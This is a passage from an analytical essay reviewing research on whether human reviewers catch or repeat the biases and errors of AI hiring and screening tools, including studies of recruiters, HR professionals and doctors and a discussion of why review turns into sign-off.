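Without AI, people chose the two groups about equally often. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they favoured the same group as the AI 85% to 91% of the time.

Participants did resist severe bias a little. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards White candidates raised the rate from 49% to 90%, while complete agreement with the AI would have raised it to 100%. Participants therefore undid about a fifth of the effect that complete agreement would have produced. In the other severe conditions, they undid about a fifth to a third.

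The researchers had chosen the four suitable CVs to be about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. The results therefore don't show that people accept obviously bad candidates. The hospital storekeeper's case is different because her CV contained evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Moderate bias is also nearly impossible to detect in one list, and each participant saw only one moderately biased list, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. A recruiter who handles hundreds of lists from the same software would be more likely to notice the bias if they compared the lists.

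Some participants were also careless. In 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%), they chose the unsuitable fifth man, although the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues removed those trials, and others affected by an error in the recommendation rates, which left 1,526. Press coverage has sometimes overstated the participants' expertise. For example, Norton (2026) describes members of an online panel as recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

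Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, but severe bias still influenced their choices when it contradicted a common stereotype. In those cases, their choices moved by an average of 49% from those they made without AI. When severe bias matched a stereotype, such as by favouring White men for high-status jobs, their choices moved by only 4%. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of discrimination. Wilson told HRD, in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". This part of the analysis was exploratory, so other researchers would need to repeat it.

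The study also tried a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test times people as they sort words and pictures to measure how closely they associate a racial group with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by about 13% among participants who took the test first.

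That is weak support for using the test to make reviewers more independent. None of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian men for low-status jobs, which is less stereotyped but does not help those men. The test also changed how job status affected participants' choices, but the study found no significant change in how closely they followed the AI.

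### Recruiters who corrected part of the imbalance

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. Their data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. For every vacancy, the software offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. Recruiters looked through the list for 37,070 vacancies and relied entirely on their own searches for the other 21,695.

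The study measures gender balance with the conditional demographic parity ratio, which is a woman's chance of being selected divided by a man's:

ratio = P(selected | woman in the pool) ÷ P(selected | man in the pool)

A ratio of 1.0 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are under-represented. If recruiters contact 100 of every 10,000 men in the pool, a ratio of 0.85 means they contact 85 of every 10,000 women.

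| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all vacancies | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| AI's top candidates, where recruiters used the list | 37,070 | 0.710 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – of these, picked from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by later manual search | 37,070 | 0.876 |

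"Top candidates" means the first names on the AI's list, up to the number the recruiter eventually contacted. If Jobindex had let the software contact them automatically, the result would have been less balanced than any the recruiters produced.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairer than either alone. The comparison between recruiters with and without AI is the weakest part of their case. They give the gap as 0.063 in the text, but the figures in their table imply 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). The larger number is the gap between the later manual searches and recruiters working alone (0.876 − 0.813), so they may have attached it to the wrong comparison.

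Even the smaller gap may have little to do with the AI. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on a vacancy's apparent difficulty and its industry. The AI's untouched lists were already more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters chose to use them. The full list of 100 scored 0.659 for those vacancies and 0.642 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where recruiters skipped it. That difference of almost 0.05 is at least as large as the difference between the two groups of recruiters, so differences between the vacancies alone could explain the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI.

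Comparing results for the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates scored 0.710 and the candidates recruiters picked from it scored 0.791. Recruiters working alone scored 0.813, so those who used the list closed about four-fifths of the gap between the AI's choices and those of recruiters working alone. If the vacancies where recruiters used the list were already easier to balance, the share is probably nearer half. Either figure is well above the fifth to a third in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things.

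The combined score of 0.854 is much closer to the score for manual searches than to the score for picks from the AI's list, which implies that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the list. Jobindex recruiters corrected the AI's choices, but their own searches had a larger effect on the final result.

It isn't clear how recruiters corrected the gender imbalance, because Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for diversity, perhaps without realising it, but that would be difficult unless other details in a CV revealed the candidate's gender. Kaya and Bogers also suspect that the software learned old biases from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters may have improved the balance by accident, because they judged CVs on different grounds from the software.

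The ratio is also an imperfect measure of fairness because, despite the word "conditional", the main results compare selected candidates with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they suited the vacancy. If most vacancies were for electricians, most of whom are men, a perfectly fair recruiter would score below 1.0. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing candidates within 87 job categories. Women were still under-represented in about 85% of them, including electrical work (0.59) and nursing (0.87), but over-represented in executive management (1.39). The categories are broad, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the remaining gaps.

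Jobindex also doesn't know whether employers hired the people its recruiters contacted. It does record whether candidates replied with interest, and vacancies with better gender balance had almost the same rate of positive replies as the others. This is mildly reassuring, but an interested candidate isn't necessarily a suitable one, and nobody checked whether the candidates recruiters dropped from the AI's list were worse than the ones they added.

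### Professionals in experiments

An experiment with professionals falls between these two results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had already taken a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness. Each professional was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, with an average payment of about €6 in HR.

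Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more closely than the discriminatory one, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

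The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. When two applicants are closely matched, a person is almost equally likely to choose either one, so a small influence in the same direction each time will change the totals. An employer's reviewers could therefore disagree with the AI often, as these professionals did, and still produce biased results.

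EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that summarised the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. Whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on what the employer would otherwise do, because the generic AI deciding alone would have favoured men far more strongly than the professionals did.

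In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

AI advice can also correct a reviewer's bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested how people evaluating applicants for technology jobs respond to an AI's scores. According to Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process*, the 500 recruiters in the experiment consistently gave women lower scores than men when they knew the applicant's gender. The difference vanished when the researchers hid the applicant's gender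 or showed it alongside an AI score.

Leibbrandt told Monash that recruiters used the score as an "aid and anchor". People's judgments move towards an anchor whether or not it is right, so this result is compatible with the bias Wilson and colleagues found. The recruiters improved because the AI's scores were fairer than their own. Avery and colleagues estimate that using the AI would produce less gender diversity than recruiters achieve alone only if it were substantially biased against women. Their estimate applies to one tool and one industry, but it suggests that reviewers can start out biased and need correcting too.

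### Why the results differ

Expertise may not explain the difference between the Jobindex recruiters, who do this work every day, and Wilson and colleagues' participants, most of whom probably don't. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience resisted the AI better, and Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals kept more distance from the AI but still let its bias through. Professionals also have their own biases. Macquarie University's *From bias to balance* describes an experiment in which 238 HR professionals chose disabled candidates 34% of the time in complex decisions, when a neutral choice would have been 50%. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

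In the Jobindex data, individual skill also seems to matter less than how the employer organises the work. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, and Kaya and Bogers think the shared search system may be the reason. Expertise may still help a reviewer recognise a plain mistake, such as failing to count work in a hospital store as logistics experience. These studies can't show whether it does, because they measured bias across groups of similar candidates and did not plant errors that someone who knows the trade would spot.

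Lack of time may have made the online participants rely more on the AI. They had about a minute for each suitable CV, which Wilson and colleagues chose to resemble real screening. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why gender balance varied from month to month. They also found better balance at stages that required more attention. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

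Neither study deliberately varied the time, however, so time is a plausible cause that they didn't test directly. The difficulty of the decision may matter as much. In the experiment Macquarie University describes, the bias against disabled candidates shrank considerably when the decisions were simpler. A reviewer's effort can also fall over weeks, which a 25-minute experiment wouldn't detect.

Hiding candidates' race or gender from reviewers can reduce discrimination, but it also makes the software's bias harder to detect. Hiding gender removed the bias among the technology recruiters, and Jobindex's masking may protect candidates in the same way. Reviewers don't always discriminate when they can see this information, though. Wilson and colleagues' participants could see each candidate's race and chose evenly until the AI recommended otherwise. With masking, a Jobindex recruiter can't easily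 see that a list contains too few women, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names to measure the imbalance. An employer that hides this information from reviewers therefore needs someone else to check the totals by race and gender.

People who notice a bias for themselves may respond better than people who receive a general warning. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested biased hiring recommendations on 260 people, about 40% of whom had hiring experience. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants relied less on the AI when they noticed that its recommendations were biased. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study knew from the start that their AI might discriminate, but followed it as much as others followed a fair one. Perhaps they didn't connect the warning with any particular pair of applicants.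 The people who noticed a bias may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is whether reviewers could search beyond the AI's list. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three people from five, and Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals had to choose one from each pair, so they could reject the AI's favourite only by taking one of the few alternatives shown. Jobindex recruiters who disliked the list could search the whole CV database, and the people they found this way were more evenly balanced (0.876) than those they picked from the list for the same vacancies (0.791).

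Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, found a similar pattern in the quality of selections. They gave people an AI-generated ranking of applicants and recorded how widely each person looked for information before choosing. Those who searched more intensively made better selections, and those who did not search at all did poorly. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, did not change this relationship.

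Neither study proves that searching caused the improvement. Conscientious people may both search more and choose better. At Jobindex, the AI's list may have used up many of the best-matching men, so that later searches turned up more women automatically. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched from the start scored only 0.813, though they were working on different vacancies. To test whether searching helps, an employer could randomly assign recruiters to get either a closed list or the same list with access to the whole database. Evaluators who don't know which group selected each candidate could then judge all the selections.

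## Why does review turn into sign-off?

Review usually turns into sign-off because the employer has made approving quicker than checking, and sometimes safer for the reviewer. The recruiter who approved the hospital storekeeper's rejection may have known the trade and wanted to be fair. But with hundreds of cases waiting and nothing to gain from disagreeing, even a good recruiter will approve most of what an agent recommends.

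### Too many cases for the time

Suppose an employer gives a recruiter two hours to review 300 recommendations, which is 24 seconds for each. A recruiter who reads 240 words a minute could read 96 words of each application in that time, but would have no time left to think about them.

A real check of one file takes much longer. The times in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Step | Seconds |
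|---|---|
| Open the application and read the recommendation | 10 |
| Read a CV of 600 words | 150 |
| Compare it with the job criteria | 30 |
| Look into one doubt, such as what running a hospital store involves | 60 |
| Decide and record a reason | 20 |
| Total | 270 |

At four and a half minutes each, 300 checks would take 22.5 hours. In the two hours available, the recruiter could finish 26.

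An experienced recruiter wouldn't read every CV in full. If they spent 12 seconds on each of 270 clear cases, they would have 66 minutes left for the other 30, or 132 seconds each. That is only half the time a real check needs, and the recruiter would first have to know which 30 to pick. The storekeeper's application would probably have ended up among the clear cases, because the agent had written in its note that she had no logistics experience.

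Other kinds of reviewers have the same problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor there, on the people who oversee Google's automated protection against spam in Gmail. He says they have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account.

Generative AI has also added to recruiters' caseloads, because applicants use it too. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. Several described a flood of irrelevant or suspiciously perfect applications, and one wondered why a salesperson would apply for a content editor job. Recruiters responded by using more AI to filter applications, and some now also spend time checking whether applicants are real.

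### A case file the agent has already written

Extra time helps less if the reviewer spends it on material that the AI has already selected and interpreted. Surati and colleagues asked recruiters how much control they thought they had over hiring, and had them reconstruct their most recent hire in detail. Most felt that they alone made the decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. But in their accounts, AI wrote the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides that recruiters used to judge candidates, and summarised the CVs and interviews. Surati and colleagues call AI in this role an "invisible architect".

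One recruiter pastes an AI summary of each interview into the candidate's file for the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but the recruiter says people very rarely go back to it. The manager may read the summary carefully and still not know that it left out the candidate's best answer.

Recruiters tended to describe the AI's part as low-level work. One recruiter who used an AI tool for initial screening compared it to a filter and said she didn't need to double-check whom it removed. Another uses an agent that approves about 15% of candidates, and says she can "almost blindly" move them on to an interview. She still feels in control because she is responsible for the result and the agent does only what she tells it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she may have causal power over the agent but lacks epistemic access to the candidates it turned down.

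People can miss mistakes in the framing even when they are in plain view. A director of recruitment described how his team used an AI-generated scoring guide without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, so the team ranked candidates inappropriately. Every later check of a candidate's score would have repeated the mistake.

These interviews are good evidence of how people can lose control of decisions, but not of how often they do. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found through acquaintances and referrals. They chose people who used generative AI in hiring, and they relied on what those people remembered. They did not test whether the AI's framing led to worse hires, and in one case it may have led to a better hire. A chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a member of her team already knew, but she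 reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did very well on the assessments.

### Approval is the quickest button

A recruiter can usually agree with a recommendation in one click. To override it, they may have to write a reason, reopen the application and tell the hiring manager. If this takes three extra minutes, each override uses up the time for seven or eight other cases. A recruiter who overrides ten of the 300 recommendations spends half an hour on them, which leaves under 19 seconds to check each of the other 290.

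Fern Halper, an industry analyst, warns in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that reviewers often just approve whatever an agent sends them. This is her professional opinion, and she has not measured how often it happens. Surati and colleagues offer some indirect support, since their participants often kept using AI that didn't work well. One recruiter found that ChatGPT wrote poor search queries, but she often tried it again later instead of writing her own. If people put up with output they know is bad because it saves effort, they will probably also approve output that only might be bad.

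### No authority, and a price for disagreeing

Some reviewers can see a mistake but can't correct it. Ibrahim Diallo's director, for example, couldn't stop the system from removing his access. After a few experiences like this, a reviewer has little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, told TechTarget that "human in the loop" is a meaningless phrase when the person has no authority to stop the process. He adds that nobody will stop it unless they can do so without penalty. This too is opinion, but it fits the pressure that participants described to Surati and colleagues. One said her company had made greater use of AI a goal for the next year and had told each member of her group to look for ways to achieve it. An employee with that target may find it awkward to keep reporting that the AI is wrong.

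The penalty can be informal. Suppose the recruiter thinks there is a 60% chance that the hospital storekeeper could do the warehouse job. If they reinstate her, there is a 40% chance that the hiring manager finds her unsuitable and asks why they ignored the system. If they approve the rejection, there is a 60% chance that the company has turned away a suitable person, but nobody will find out. Approval is therefore safer for the recruiter, even though reinstatement is better for the applicant.

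Leave requests create a similar imbalance. A manager who overrides the agent's refusal has to answer for the short-staffed shift, while one who upholds the refusal can cite both the policy and the agent.

### Why a better AI may get less checking

Even a reviewer who is paid to be accurate may check less when the AI is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua that predates today's AI agents, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

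He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions of it. The weaker AI was right about 75% of the time, the better one about 85%, and the third, a benchmark, was always right. He told the recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows his estimates for the last 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

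| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Always-right AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, and made at least as many correct decisions. They also scored slightly higher on a ten-point scale that factored in their confidence.

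Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a model in which checking has a cost, C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. A recruiter who checks always finds the right answer. One who follows the AI saves the effort but accepts its chance of being wrong, so it pays to check only when

chance that the AI is wrong > C

Suppose C, the recruiter's effort to check a decision, is 0.20. If the AI is right 75% of the time, its 0.25 chance of being wrong is above C, so the recruiter checks and every decision is correct. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its 0.15 chance of being wrong is below C, so the recruiter follows it and 15% of decisions are wrong. The more accurate AI leads to worse decisions even though the recruiter behaves sensibly, because C is the recruiter's effort, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the applicant. In the full model, the AI's certainty varies from candidate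 to candidate, and the recruiter checks only the uncertain cases.

The recruiters in the experiment were much less reliable than the one in the model. Without AI, they spent 20 seconds on each application, close to the 24 seconds in the time budget, and got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. They only had to judge a single ability from a short profile, which is easier than deciding whether somebody suits a job.

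Their overrides of the better AI were often mistaken too. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations and made 74 correct decisions, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 85. These figures imply that about eight overrides corrected a mistake and about 18 introduced one. This group also spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI, so "falling asleep" is a misleading description of them.

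Jason Collins (2024) makes a similar point in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, and doubts the headline result. Chance could easily have produced the difference in correct decisions between recruiters given the weaker AI and those given the better one. Only the confidence-based score separated the two groups, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs, but they also said that the better one had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't reappear if the experiment were repeated, but he thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to.

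Later studies partly support Dell'Acqua's model. A recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues stopped double-checking her filter because she trusted it, as the model predicts. But the HR and banking professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues paid little attention to their AI whether it was fair or discriminatory. The HBS AI Institute still counts Dell'Acqua's experiment among its foundational research, but Dell'Acqua works there, so this isn't independent confirmation. There is fairly good evidence that people check a system less when they trust it. The stronger claim, that a better AI can make the final decisions worse, is plausible but rests on a weak result.

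### Reviewers who lose the skill

A recruiter who rarely reads a CV without help may become worse at reading one. Surati and colleagues found signs of this, especially among junior recruiters. One with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to end up unable to do her job without it. Another recruiter used AI to write screening questions about technologies she hadn't studied, and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter.

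Halper describes how review can suffer when agents take over routine cases. Junior staff no longer learn the process by handling those cases, but their employer still expects them to resolve the difficult ones that agents pass on. In payroll, for example, a clerk who has never calculated final pay by hand may not notice that an agent has left out pay for unused holiday.

The evidence that recruiters lose skills comes from their own accounts, and the study did not test them. Some had also learned from AI. One recruiter says ChatGPT taught her Excel formulas that she can now write alone, and the woman with the prompter used AI to understand the jobs she was filling. The evidence from aviation is older and stronger. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research which found that pilots' skills decline when automation takes over, and that their awareness of what the aircraft is doing generally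 falls.

Surati and colleagues also noticed that several recruiters fell back on gut instinct and whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, because they no longer trusted polished CVs and wanted to contribute something that AI couldn't. One admitted that this left "so much room for bias". A recruiter who has stopped checking qualifications may therefore still override the agent, but for worse reasons.

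### Cover for the system, blame for the reviewer

Green (2021) is the main source of the argument that human review shields automation from criticism. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the supervision that government policies require. He argues that the requirement still reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. If an algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

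The same could happen at the warehouse company. Suppose a trial shows that the agent often rejects people with unusual careers, and the legal department objects to buying it. The HR director promises that a recruiter will approve every rejection, and the company buys the agent. The agent makes the same mistakes, and the recruiter has 24 seconds to find each one. Without the promise, the company might have demanded a better agent or kept screening applications by hand.

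Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that a government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. A private employer has no equivalent of this public approval, but it could still ask for evidence that oversight works before it relies on a reviewer.

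When an automated system fails, its reviewer can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The reviewer had little control over the system but takes the blame for the failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators, misled by their other instruments, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made serious mistakes, but she adds that designers had given them a poor control room and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

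A recruiter with a one-line reason on the screen is also acting on poor information. If the rejected storekeeper complained of discrimination, the company's records would show the recruiter's name beside the decision, but they might not show how many other cases the recruiter had that afternoon or who wrote the criteria.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents. Most wrongful rejections attract no attention, so recruiters will seldom take the blame in public. She also studied how the press and the public assign blame, not who is legally liable, so her account doesn't settle what would happen to the recruiter or the company in court.

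### Does review have to fail?

Defenders of human review can reply that it turns into sign-off when employers arrange it badly, and that employers can change the arrangements. An employer decides how many cases a recruiter gets, what the screen shows, how long an override takes and what happens to people who disagree. Recruiters at Jobindex, for example, could search for candidates beyond the AI's list, and they corrected part of its gender imbalance.

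Elish's own work supports this reply. She says that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as a counterexample. In the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents after technicians typed a series of commands too quickly. Investigators had months to investigate before the accidents became widely known, and they traced the cause to the software. The manufacturer was blamed, although a technician had been at the controls each time.

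Green accepts that how far oversight can be improved is an open empirical question. His evidence is a strong reason not to assume that human review will work, but it can't rule out arrangements that nobody has tried. Dell'Acqua's experiment also suggests that reviewers' attention isn't fixed, since recruiters with the same task and the same bonus spent one and a half times as long on each application when they had the weaker AI.

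Review doesn't have to fail, but fixing it is harder than the reply suggests. An employer can add an override button in an afternoon, but a real check of those 300 recommendations would take 22.5 hours instead of two, and many employers bought the agent to save that time.

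## Does adding a person make the decision better?

A reviewer who catches some of an agent's mistakes can still make its decisions worse, because they may also overturn recommendations that were right. Review improves accuracy only if

errors corrected > correct recommendations overturned

When there are only two possible decisions, such as interview or reject, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. This gets harder as the agent gets better, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to wrongly override a correct recommendation.

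Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 recommendations, catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 10% of the right ones.

| Agent's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 77.5% |
| 85% | 60 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 82.5% |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 87.5% |

The recruiter improves the weakest agent and makes the other two worse, despite being four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. With the best agent, only 20 of their 115 overrides are right. If the agent's error rate is e, review helps only if

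share of errors caught × e > share of correct recommendations overturned × (1 − e)

This recruiter therefore helps only when the agent is wrong more than 20% of the time.

Real recruiters probably override an agent less often when they know it is good. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did, but those with the better AI still introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an employer may not. If turning away a good applicant does much more harm than spending an hour interviewing a poor one, a reviewer who reinstates two unsuitable people for every suitable one may still be worth having. An employer may also judge decisions by standards other than accuracy, such as gender balance. Recruiters at Jobindex chose a more even mix of women and men than the software did, but Kaya and Bogers could not tell whether those people were better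 at the jobs.

### When people improve on the AI

Medicine offers a clearer test than hiring, because experts can often establish the right answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, and compares the result with seven sets of diagnoses. In each set, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The table shows two of the seven sets.

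| | Knee MRI scans | Videos of bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of doctors after seeing the AI's diagnosis | 77% | 80% |
| AI errors corrected | 203 of 306 | 1,199 of 2,865 |
| Correct AI diagnoses overturned | 249 of 1,242 | 424 of 7,715 |

The doctors reading MRI scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but also overturned a fifth of its correct diagnoses. Because the AI had made four times as many correct diagnoses as errors, the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's. The doctors watching the bowel videos corrected only 42% of the errors, but they did better because they kept nearly 95% of the correct diagnoses.

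Doctors using AI were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided doctors in three of the seven sets. In all three, the unaided doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, and the doctors' final diagnoses with AI were less accurate than the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI discourages people from stepping in. That doesn't fit the MRI results well, since the doctors there departed from the AI in 29% of cases, and their problem was choosing the wrong ones. The exact figures won't carry over to hiring, because five of the seven sets used a simulated AI and recruiters often see an agent's recommendation before they have formed their own view.

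A much larger body of research shows a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, the paper reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

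The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen and pool of participants for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own 73%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

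These experiments mostly predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been disappearing. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found it again with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

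AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The tasks also varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in one company's hiring. "The better of the two" is a demanding comparison because the researchers could see afterwards which had done better, whereas an employer choosing between a recruiter and an agent often doesn't know which is better.

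### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so it is hard to count good and bad overrides in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, judged these overrides indirectly by studying 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could still hire whom they liked. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

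Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the scores of the applicants each manager had to choose from. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

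How long people stayed mattered a great deal to these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Among the quarter or so of hires with data on output per hour, the study found no sign that managers were picking people who worked faster but left sooner.

A typical exception seems to shorten a hire's stay only modestly. According to Human Resources Online, when managers hired a yellow applicant and later filled other openings with the green applicants they had passed over, the green applicants stayed about 8% longer, or roughly a week on a stay of 99 days.

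The firms did not randomly give some managers more freedom than others, so the managers who made more exceptions may have differed in other ways. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The company that sold the test supplied the data. The result is an average, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake or that the firms should have banned exceptions.

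Hoffman's study is still the best evidence here against letting managers overrule a recommendation freely, because these managers had interviews as well as the test score. Hoffman says in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* that managers sometimes override when they believe they have additional information, but in his study that belief was often wrong, or the information didn't help. The research first appeared in 2015 and concerned a fixed questionnaire for jobs with a single task, so it suggests a risk in overseeing AI agents but doesn't measure it.

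A 2026 field experiment by Avery and colleagues compared recruiters with AI but didn't test overrides. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn to see who had a job and how senior it was. The AI's scores predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

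The recruiters made familiar mistakes. Their scores changed with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer affected how they judged the rest. They also bunched their scores together, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. The AI's shortlists included more women and more people from under-represented racial groups.

Having a good job a year later doesn't prove that someone would have done well in the job they applied for. Many large companies also use this tool, so its scores might partly predict whom other users will hire. But if the AI is that much better than recruiters at judging interviews, the medical results and the meta-analyses suggest that letting a recruiter freely overrule it will probably make decisions less accurate than the AI's alone.

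### When AI gathers the evidence and people decide
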